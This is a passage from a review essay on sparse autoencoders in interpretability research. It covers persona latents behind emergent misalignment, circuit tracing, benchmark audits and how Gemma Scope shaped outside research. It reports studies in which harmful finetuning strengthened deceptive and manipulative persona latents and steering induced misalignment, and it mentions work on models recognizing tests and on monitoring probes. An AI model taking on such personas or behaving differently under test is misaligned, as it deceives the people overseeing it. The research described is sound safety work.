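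The researchers already knew what was wrong when they achieved these successes. To test the method without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking on the finetuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. Showing that the latents caused the behaviour still required prompts that elicit it. The researchers call their case relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was easy to grade and a short finetuning run had changed little else in the model.

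The result has since held up outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared four open models before and after harmful finetuning in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Finetuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and being an assistant. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

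### Following a computation through the model

The persona studies show which latents matter but not how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduces a method for following these steps, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder that approximates them, then produces an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the input words, the active latents and the possible next words, and each connection shows how much one node contributed to another.

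The contributions are exact because of a simplification that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain. The program runs the prompt once and then holds the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps at the values they took. Everything between one latent and the next is then linear, so

reading of latent t = sum over earlier latents s of (f_s · w_st) + contributions from input words and errors + a constant

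where f_s is the strength of latent s, and w_st is a number that stays fixed for this prompt. A reading of 3 might consist of 2.2 from one latent, 0.6 from another and 0.2 from errors. A single backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to latent t. The older method switched off each latent in turn and needed a separate run of the model for every one.

Because the program takes the attention patterns as given, the graph often leaves out whatever made the model attend to one word and not another. The error nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce, so a graph explains little when most of the influence comes from them. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also write directly to a much later layer a result that the model works out in several stages. The graph then gets the result right but misrepresents how the model computed it.

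Some of the findings would have been hard to guess. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme, and interventions on the latents confirmed this. When it added 36 and 59, one latent represented a last digit of 5 and another a sum of roughly 40 and 50, which together give 95. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison also highlights that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

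Anthropic released an open library for circuit tracing on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the library's graphs for Gemma are based on transcoders from Gemma Scope. These transcoders had performed worse than SAEs in DeepMind's tests, but they became a standard example for Anthropic's method two months after DeepMind deprioritized SAE research. In their paper on the library, Hanna and colleagues use them to show how to load a model and to trace how Gemma continues "The keys on the cabinet".

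The *circuit-tracer* library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open work, and people can use it through Neuronpedia without programming. Its PyPI page lists transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and includes an example that loads a set from Gemma Scope 2. Some DeepMind researchers also stayed involved, and Neuronpedia advertises a video course on attribution graphs in *The Residual Stream* with hosts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

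### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these successes and the earlier failures do not conflict. SAEs underperformed in tests where the researcher started with a concept and had to detect it, add it to a text or remove it from a model, but did well when the researcher had to find the concept. The OpenAI study fits this pattern, since the researchers knew about the misbehaviour but not the persona behind it.

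SAEs lose the first kind of test for good reasons. Their reconstructions omit information that a probe on the original activations can use, and prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt can produce a list of concepts that nobody has named yet.

The examples a latent misses also matter less in discovery than in monitoring. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check by labeling the headlines for protest directly, and no longer needs the latent. A monitor for harmful requests has no second check, so it lets through every request on which its latent doesn't activate.

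The main evidence on hypotheses comes from a study by Movva and others. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, and selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline. A language model then described each latent as a hypothesis. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. Rajamanoharan had doubted whether SAEs suggest better ideas than methods that need no training beforehand. The study is some evidence that they do for collections of text, although it shares a lead author with *Position*.

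Researchers have also applied this approach to the human ratings used to train chat models. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. Developers might not have thought to test for these preferences.

Someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept all of this and still see little reason to invest in SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view. They also acknowledge that their division may be too neat, since SAEs have had some good results on known concepts.

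### Whether the standard benchmark works

Most researchers who kept improving SAEs compared new designs using SAEBench, a library that collects the usual measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these measures. Two of them test probes that use only a few latents. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one, called sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. A third measure is the auto-interpretation score, and a fourth, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing others.

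The remaining two come from Marks and colleagues' work on SHIFT. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to a misleading cue such as gender. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), researchers train a probe for each of several classes, switch off the latents that matter most to one probe, and measure whether its accuracy falls more than the others'.

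Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, 95 percent confidence requires a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s

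| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

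For TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would need almost twice the average score before a single run could show that it is better.

SCR and TPP can give worse SAEs higher scores, which is a more serious problem than noise because more runs can't solve it. Chanin trained four SAEs and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, SCR with many latents switched off tended to give higher scores to SAEs that had recovered the features less well. Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

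The other measures can separate very different SAEs but often fail to distinguish the small variations that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, two are sae-probes with 1 or 5 latents, and the last is RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several others, a different version scored best from each of the three starting points, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked one more or less at random.

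Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly, but DeepMind's team regretted relying on that measure. The audit means that many improvements reported since 2024 could be noise and that researchers may have missed real improvements, though it does not show that SAEs are bad.

### Whether readable latents steer better

People often justify steering with SAEs by saying that one can read what a latent stands for before using it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more readable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each an auto-interpretation score and a steering score from the *AxBench* procedure, then compared every SAE with every other using Kendall's rank coefficient:

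τ = (pairs on which the two scores agree − pairs on which they disagree) / all pairs

This version of the coefficient leaves ties aside. It was 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 when about 50 latents were active per token. In SAEs with 320 or more active latents, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

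The researchers suspected that many latents have little effect on what the model writes, so they measured how much amplifying each latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They then steered with the latents that changed it most. This raised steering scores by an average of about 53 percent over the best earlier method that selects latents by their effect on the output. Among the latents selected this way, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

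Anyone steering a model should therefore choose latents by their effect on its output, not by how clear their descriptions are. *AxBench* had not done this, which may partly explain the SAEs' poor result there. The finding also weakens the case for steering with SAEs, since the readable label was supposed to be their advantage over an ordinary steering vector.

### Latents that change from one training run to the next

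A description of a latent is more informative about the model if a second SAE finds the same latent. Paulo and Belrose had shown that many latents do not recur. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents that matter most to a model's predictions can be the least likely to recur. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

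They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many language models produce on certain tokens. In some models these are so large that a single direction accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in the activations. An SAE must reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. Let v be the direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The SAE can use one latent that points along v, or two that point along v + u and v − u. When those two fire equally, the u parts cancel and leave only v. Since any u will do, each training run can learn a different pair. Switching off one latent of the pair also leaves an unwanted u in the activation, which makes the predictions worse and the latent look important.

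The sparsity penalty affects which solution an SAE learns. If each latent's direction has length 1, rebuilding v at strength 1 from the pair requires a strength of 0.71 for each latent, so the pair's L1 penalty is 1.41, compared with 1 for the single latent. TopK does not penalize strength. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which SAE designers had dropped to avoid shrinkage, had apparently also made the latents more stable.

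Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variation, and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything ≈ (1 − w) · unexplained share of the rest

In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.89 percent of the variation (w ≈ 0.9989). Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but missed 33 percent of the variation outside that direction, where most of the content is.

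Gemma 2 is much less affected. In its two smaller models, the dominant direction accounts for 70 to 78 percent of the variation, and 87 to 92 percent of the most important latents recurred, so work based on the first Gemma Scope is probably less affected by this fault than work on most other models. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall figure. A simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of important latents that recur to between 73 and 99.5 percent. Even with this remedy, only 44 to 68 percent of all latents recurred, so it remains doubtful that there is a single right dictionary.

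Part of the instability may come from too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-latent probing were already close to the level reached with 500 million. But in one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched a latent in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, rising to 29 percent with 50 million. Delisle and Tan used activations from only 5 million tokens of text, but the L1 penalty also affected stability on that same text, so data was not the only cause.

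A group that only wants to probe or reconstruct activations could therefore train a usable SAE with far less data than DeepMind used, but a group that wants to make claims about individual latents needs much more. Some other measures in the study also hardly changed with more data, but this is weaker evidence because one of them, TPP, does not track quality, according to Chanin.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to the problem in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* by dropping the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes each latent in one pass and cannot fully correct for overlap between directions, as in the example of three directions in a plane. Their method, BeFOND, adjusts the latents repeatedly for each activation, so that a latent which explains part of the input reduces the evidence for others that overlap with it. Rare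 features normally take longer to learn, and BeFOND also corrects for this.

On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND matched the tested Gemma Scope SAEs in sparse probing after about 6 million tokens, whereas DeepMind's SAEs used 8 billion. But Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs also probe well after 5 million tokens, which makes the difference less striking. The token count also leaves out the extra compute needed for BeFOND's repeated adjustments. More promisingly, BeFOND kept improving with wider dictionaries, up to 524,000 latents, while the other methods mostly levelled off.

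### Matching theorems across proof languages

SAEs showed one of their clearest gains over raw activations in matching mathematical statements across formal languages, a task far from safety. Computer languages for formal proofs, such as Lean 4, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath, can express the same theorem in very different notation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to find the counterpart of a Lean statement among all the statements in another language, after removing names and comments that would give it away.

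They ran each statement through Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131K latents, and averaged each latent's strength over the tokens. Then they borrowed a weighting from text search that reduces the influence of common latents:

weight of a latent = log(N / (1 + number of statements on which it fires)), or 0 if this is negative

N is the number of statements. With 1,000 statements, a latent that fires on 999 gets a weight of 0, and one that fires on 9 gets 4.6. The best match is the statement whose weighted list is closest in direction. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct answer, so first place counts as 1 and tenth as 0.1.

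| Method | Lean to Isabelle | Lean to HOL Light | Lean to Metamath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.912 | 0.539 | 0.210 |
| Matching the text itself | 0.825 | 0.741 | 0.615 |
| SAE latents, unweighted | 0.882 | 0.493 | 0.095 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.865 | 0.349 | 0.146 |
| SAE latents, weighted | 0.961 | 0.898 | 0.661 |

The random dictionary has the same width and sparsity as the SAE, so the comparison shows that the gain depends on what the SAE learned. The gain also depends on the weighting, since the unweighted latents did worse than the raw activations. Rarity weighting needs a list in which common and rare content have separate entries, and raw activations mix the two.

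The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline. On Metamath, the SAE beat Gemma's raw activations by 0.45 but simple text matching by only 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations scored higher on Metamath, at 0.646, and the *Llama Scope* SAE improved on them by 0.14. An embedding model of similar size, trained for search, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the mathematics tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the embedding model may have seen the statements during training, but acknowledge that Gemma may have too.

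The method also worked beyond mathematics. With Gemma, it beat raw activations on all 12 tasks in the study, including matching database columns and medical terms, although text matching did slightly better on program code. Unlike a search model, it needed no examples of correct matches, which people may not have for a new pair of systems.

This result only partly fits the division between known and unknown concepts, because the researchers knew what a correct answer was but did not have to name the concepts that two statements share. No single latent had to be reliable, since each match rests on many latents. Researchers in the persona study and the work on click hypotheses instead dealt with faulty latents by checking each candidate before relying on it. SAEs have done best where users could tolerate or catch faulty latents, which is not possible with a monitor that depends on one or a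 few of them.

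## Whether the releases steered outside research

In 2025 and 2026, many SAE researchers with no connection to DeepMind used SAEs that DeepMind had trained. The two suites may have affected how many people worked on SAEs, which models and layers they studied, and what they concluded. There is good evidence that the suites affected which models and layers people studied. Their effect on the number of researchers is hard to measure. Outside researchers often reached conclusions that were unwelcome to anyone who had invested in SAEs.

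### How a free tool can direct research

Two works describe mechanisms that may apply here, although neither studies SAEs. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research needs, which gives them more influence over academic publications, leading models and benchmarks. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. For example, neural networks became practical decades after their invention, partly because of graphics processors designed for video games.

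A free suite of SAEs could work in a similar way. Suppose a research group expects an SAE to save it six weeks of work and a probe to save it five. The group will choose the probe if it has to spend four weeks training the SAE, but it will choose the SAE if it can download one, even though its opinion of the two methods hasn't changed. A group that expects a probe to save ten weeks will use the probe either way, so a release mainly affects groups that were already close to choosing SAEs.

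Ready-made software and teaching make the SAEs even easier to use. The Hugging Face page for one part of the second suite, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, includes a few lines of code that load an SAE through SAELens. Google DeepMind also announced that the ARENA course would replace its material from the 2024 suite with Gemma Scope 2.

Supervision is a more personal channel of influence. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, as well as 15 papers at top conferences. His later MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, says he has worked with about 60 MATS participants. This is a lot for a small field. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers estimated in the Transformer Circuits Thread that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on their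 own team.

Some of the people Nanda mentored later built tools or joined his team. According to MATS, he mentored Joseph Bloom, a developer of SAELens and Neuronpedia. Nanda's call for applicants lists Arthur Conmy and Joshua Engels as former participants, and both later worked at DeepMind. Conmy now has his own group in the programme.

DeepMind staff also co-wrote much of the prominent outside work. Of seven outside studies that used the first suite, the four by Ferrando, Farrell, Leask, Kantamneni and their respective colleagues each had at least one co-author from DeepMind's team, while *AxBench*, *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the study of absorption had none. The seven are not a random sample, but this overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of the SAEs from that of the people who made them. A student who used Gemma Scope may have chosen it because it was free or because a mentor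 had helped build it.

The effect of DeepMind's prestige is even harder to isolate. A release from a leading company may persuade newcomers that a method matters, and working on it may look like a good way to get a job there. But SAEs also drew prestige from other companies. Hendrycks's complaint about excessive reverence, for example, was about Anthropic's Chris Olah.

### What each explanation predicts

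If the releases steered outside research, outside researchers should have changed their work after July 2024. If they were already interested in sparse autoencoders, the releases should mainly have made their existing plans easier. If DeepMind's supervision was decisive, the people it mentored should have behaved differently from everyone else.

| Explanation | Before July 2024 | July 2024 to March 2025 | After March 2025 |
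|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by the releases | Little outside work on SAEs, spread over various models | A jump in SAE work, concentrated on Gemma 2 and the layers with the most SAEs | Work falls as outsiders follow DeepMind's new advice, or continues on Gemma because the tools are there |
| Prior interest | Outside work already growing | Growth continues, on whichever models have good SAEs | Work continues for as long as SAEs seem useful |
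| Supervision | SAE projects common among people mentored by DeepMind staff | Those people adopt Gemma Scope first and most often | Those people move to DeepMind's new topics, while others carry on |

SAE work could have either increased or decreased after March 2025 if the releases steered outside research, so the total amount of work cannot refute steering. The topics researchers studied and the models they used are more informative.

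The timing also makes DeepMind's influence on outside research hard to isolate. Anthropic and OpenAI published their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in May and June 2024, so a rise in SAE research that autumn could be due to those papers as easily as to Gemma Scope. In March 2025, DeepMind announced it was moving away from SAE research, which gave other researchers a reason to do the same. But that same month, Anthropic published its circuit-tracing results, which gave them a new reason to train transcoders.

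### How many people worked on SAEs

Nobody appears to have published a count of SAE papers by quarter. The closest substitute is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the University of Luxembourg. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of papers on language processing, up to 12 October 2026. They selected 138 studies from 194 candidates and assigned each a main topic. The table combines three of their smaller categories into "language, text and knowledge".

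| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of dictionaries | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Language, text and knowledge | 0 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| All studies | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. They searched mainly for publications from 2024 onwards, which helps explain why 2023 has only one. They also dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a 2025 conference counts towards 2025. For example, they list OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 under 2025, although OpenAI released it in June 2024, before Gemma Scope existed. The release's effect therefore cannot be inferred from the jump from 18 to 53.

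The figures are better evidence against a collapse after DeepMind's announcement. Even if publication takes a year, most of the work published in 2026 dates from after March 2025, and there were more studies in the first nine and a half months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But most of the increase came from studies of speech and images. Without that category, the totals are 52 for 2025 and 55 for 2026, which suggests that work on language models held steady.

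The mix of topics also changed, with studies mainly about dictionary design falling from 28 percent of the total in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. This decline is consistent with researchers following DeepMind's advice to spend less effort on better reconstruction, but it also happens when a method matures and more people want to use it than redesign it.

Estimates of staff numbers are also rough. In 2025, the *Shallow Review* survey's entry *Sparse Coding* estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on sparse coding, the research area that includes SAEs. This was more than the survey estimated for pragmatic interpretability. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers had estimated 50 positions for the whole field. Different people made the two estimates using different methods, so they support the view that the area grew but don't establish how fast.

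Interest in SAEs predates the first suite. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, which collects posts from the forum, includes a research report from December 2022 and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* from October 2023. Bloom last edited the page's introduction in April 2024, so by then there were enough posts to need their own page. Sam Marks had also already shared open-source dictionaries and code for training more, in a 2023 post that Gao and colleagues cite.

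Mechanistic interpretability as a whole was also growing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The search missed much of the field, since Lamsiyah and colleagues found 18 studies on SAEs alone for 2024, and a lot of the work appears in blog posts. Still, the count tripled from 2022 to 2023, the year before Gemma Scope came out.

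Figures for the files themselves are an even weaker measure of how many people used them. Hugging Face users can "like" a collection of files, and Google DeepMind's main page for Gemma Scope 2 had 70 likes in early 2026. One part of the first suite, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, had 14 in September 2025. The two numbers are not comparable because they cover different shares of the suites at different times, and many people download files without liking them. Eight models on Hugging Face link to Lieberum and colleagues' technical report, but a researcher can use an SAE without uploading anything. Neither suite has a published download total. A citation count would not measure use either, because no tally separates papers that used Gemma Scope from papers that only cite it.

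DeepMind's SAEs therefore did not create outside interest, which continued after DeepMind deprioritized them, but they may have increased it a great deal. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind says it trained the new suite in response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". This suggests that outside demand shaped the release, but the first suite had made some of that work possible, so the releases and the outside research could have encouraged each other.

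### Which models and layers they studied

The influence is easier to see in experimental details. When Vafaii and colleagues tested their new kind of SAE in 2026, they used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, compared the results with Gemma Scope, and measured performance on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares SAEs with random baselines at layer 12 of the same model. By then, Gemma 2 2B was at least about a year and a half old.

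Layer 12 is near the middle of the model, so some researchers would have chosen it anyway. But it is also the only layer of this model with SAEs in all seven widths, so anyone studying feature splitting across many widths has to use it or train more SAEs.

For their main results on matching theorems, Yang and colleagues used an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they describe as the standard release and the one with explanations on Neuronpedia. They had to run their tests on the 27B model at layer 10, 22 or 34, because DeepMind had released no SAEs for its other layers.

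A default layer can be misleading about the rest of the model. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variation in Gemma 2 2B's activations that DeepMind's SAEs fail to explain, with and without the dominant direction that massive activations produce. The table shows their results for SAEs with 16K latents and about 40 active per token.

| Layer | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, without the dominant direction |
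|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| 12 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| 22 | 29.0% | 30.1% |

The SAE at layer 12 looks clearly better than the one at layer 22 by the usual measure, but it is slightly worse when the dominant direction is excluded. Of these three layers, the usual measure most overstates the quality of the SAE at the layer researchers use most readily.

Researchers sometimes choose a tool because others already use it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether descriptions of latents still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. It uses Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2 because its purpose is to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". That is a good reason for an audit, but the paper also adds to the work on DeepMind's SAEs, which makes them a more obvious choice for the next study.

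That study examined every layer and repeated its main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with *Llama Scope*, so researchers who use a popular suite aren't all confined to the same narrow experiment. Delisle and Tan also tested *Llama Scope* and Qwen Scope, a 2026 suite for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment used GPT-4o, which outsiders could not have examined this way. As more suites appear, researchers have less reason to choose Gemma just because it has SAEs.

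These examples show that the released tools affected some choices, but not how often. No published count gives the share of SAE papers that use Gemma. Even if there were one, Gemma 2 2B might be popular simply because it is small and capable. A better measure would compare SAE research with other interpretability research, before and after the release:

effect of the suite = change in Gemma's share of SAE papers − change in Gemma's share of other interpretability papers

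Suppose Gemma's share rose from 5 to 45 percent among SAE papers and from 5 to 20 percent among other papers. The model's general appeal would account for about 15 points of the 40-point rise among SAE papers, and the remaining 25 would be a rough estimate of the suite's effect. That estimate would be too low if some of the other papers had chosen Gemma to compare their results with SAE research.

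The second suite has SAEs at every layer, but it offers the widest choice of them at four depths: 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model. Google recommends those four to anyone who is not tracing full circuits. If these new defaults influence which layers researchers study, papers on Gemma 3 4B should cluster at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

### What they concluded

Several studies supervised by DeepMind staff reached unfavourable conclusions about SAEs, which suggests that DeepMind did not steer outsiders towards favourable ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for SAE probes, and Farrell and colleagues reported poor results on unlearning. Nanda had called for tests like these in his list of open problems.

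Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall of DeepMind, introduced SAEBench. They released more than 200 SAEs of eight designs and scored them on eight measures. They found that better scores on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better practical performance. This finding undercut the main evidence DeepMind had given for JumpReLU.

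Mentors could also have passed on their growing doubts, which would make the negative results less independent than they look. But Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to succeed, and *AxBench*, which had no DeepMind authors, also reported a negative result on steering. DeepMind published its own negative result after these studies, so the students were not repeating a position it had already announced.

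The negative results are unlikely to reflect faults particular to DeepMind's SAEs, because the studies of probing and absorption both included SAEs that other groups had trained for other companies' models. If the results did reflect such faults, a field that relied on one suite could have given up on a good method because of flaws in that suite.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe CLaS-Bench, which tests how well researchers can steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means directions from the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same technique applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. The ranking still matches the one in *AxBench*, which used Gemma.

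Researchers also reached favourable conclusions with Gemma, so the model and the suite didn't determine the outcome in advance. The survey cites a study by Gallifant and others in which SAE classifiers beat classifiers that used the model's activation at the last token. A weak baseline may partly explain this, as in the case Kantamneni and colleagues examined. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in their data and in how they select latents.

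The survey's practical advice in October 2026 is close to DeepMind's. It recommends starting with a well-tuned probe to predict something known, and including ordinary steering directions in any attempt to control a model's output. It describes SAEs as more attractive when researchers want to discover things or reuse one set of latents for many questions. DeepMind's papers may have helped spread this view, but Lamsiyah and colleagues support it with comparisons that anyone can check, several of which do not involve DeepMind.

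### Following DeepMind's new direction or keeping its old tools

After March 2025, DeepMind could influence outside researchers through its new topics or through their continued use of the SAEs it had moved on from. The people its staff mentored seem to have been influenced more by the new topics, and the wider field more by the SAEs.

In his MATS profile, Nanda now invites projects on detecting deception, explaining worrying behaviour and stopping models from noticing that they are being tested. He mentions simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning. Arthur Conmy's MATS page lists three areas: models that reason at length, strange behaviour in ordinary models, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. SAEs are not among them.

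Recent papers show a similar change. ML Anthology's list of Neel Nanda's publications includes four papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, whose titles concern traces of finetuning in activations, steering models that recognize when they are being tested, written reasoning, and planning. None of the titles mentions SAEs. The change was not complete, since Nanda also co-wrote a 2025 paper on fixing a fault in crosscoders, which are closely related to SAEs.

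MATS reduced the share of interpretability projects in its Winter 2025 programme and accepted more on evaluations, oversight and control. It presumably chose that mix before DeepMind's announcement in March, so some of the later decline in SAE projects at MATS might have happened anyway.

The influence of the older tools is easier to see outside these groups. The 2026 studies that still use Gemma 2 do so because it has SAEs, descriptions of latents and earlier results to compare with, even though DeepMind has new priorities and a newer suite.

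Staying with an old model has advantages. Vafaii and colleagues could compare their method directly with DeepMind's SAEs, and Delisle and Tan could check whether a newly discovered fault affects published work. If everyone changed models every year, each fault would be harder to trace.

The drawback is that an older model may not show the behaviour that matters. A researcher who stays with Gemma 2 2B can still study absorption just as well, but probably can't learn much about models that recognize when they are being tested.

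The gap can also grow when a company releases new models without new SAEs. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. No such suite existed for Gemma 4, so the team had to train its own SAE from scratch. The project shows that outsiders can train SAEs without DeepMind, but also why many would rather use DeepMind's. One of the team's own SAEs for Gemma 2, trained on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, had 6,144 latents, less than half as many as even the smallest SAEs in DeepMind's main release.

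The DeepMind team said the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, which suggests that too many people worked on them, but not that Gemma Scope had drawn them in. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promoted SAEs, so if the field made a mistake, the companies and outside researchers share responsibility for it.

### What DeepMind and outsiders gained

Wide use of Gemma Scope serves Google DeepMind's stated aim of making Gemma 2 the leading choice for open interpretability research. It also means that outsiders study Google's models without Google paying them. When it announced the second suite, Google DeepMind credited the first with enabling research on hallucinations, on finding secret information in a model, and on training safer models.

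The commercial benefit is less clear. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that people have downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times. Interpretability researchers can account for only a tiny part of those downloads. The suites probably help Google more by signaling responsibility and attracting researchers than by increasing downloads.

DeepMind also got better methods and evidence in return. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs with Nanda in a MATS project, and DeepMind used the technique throughout Gemma Scope 2. The cross-layer transcoders in that suite follow a design from Anthropic. Negative results from outside researchers helped DeepMind decide where to stop investing.

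The releases let outside researchers test claims they would otherwise have had to take on trust. Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption across several hundred SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* could examine every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues could run Gemma 2 9B and its 131K-latent SAE on a single 48 GB GPU.

The second suite also makes one of the main criticisms of SAEs easier to investigate. For some layers, DeepMind released several SAEs with the same width and sparsity but different random starting weights. Researchers can compare them to see which latents recur, without training their own SAEs.

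But DeepMind also decides which models outsiders can examine. Both suites cover Gemma, whose weights are public, but not Gemini, which Google sells. Outsiders could therefore repeat and dispute DeepMind's work on SAEs, but they cannot do the same for the probes that replaced SAEs in its plans and now monitor Gemini.
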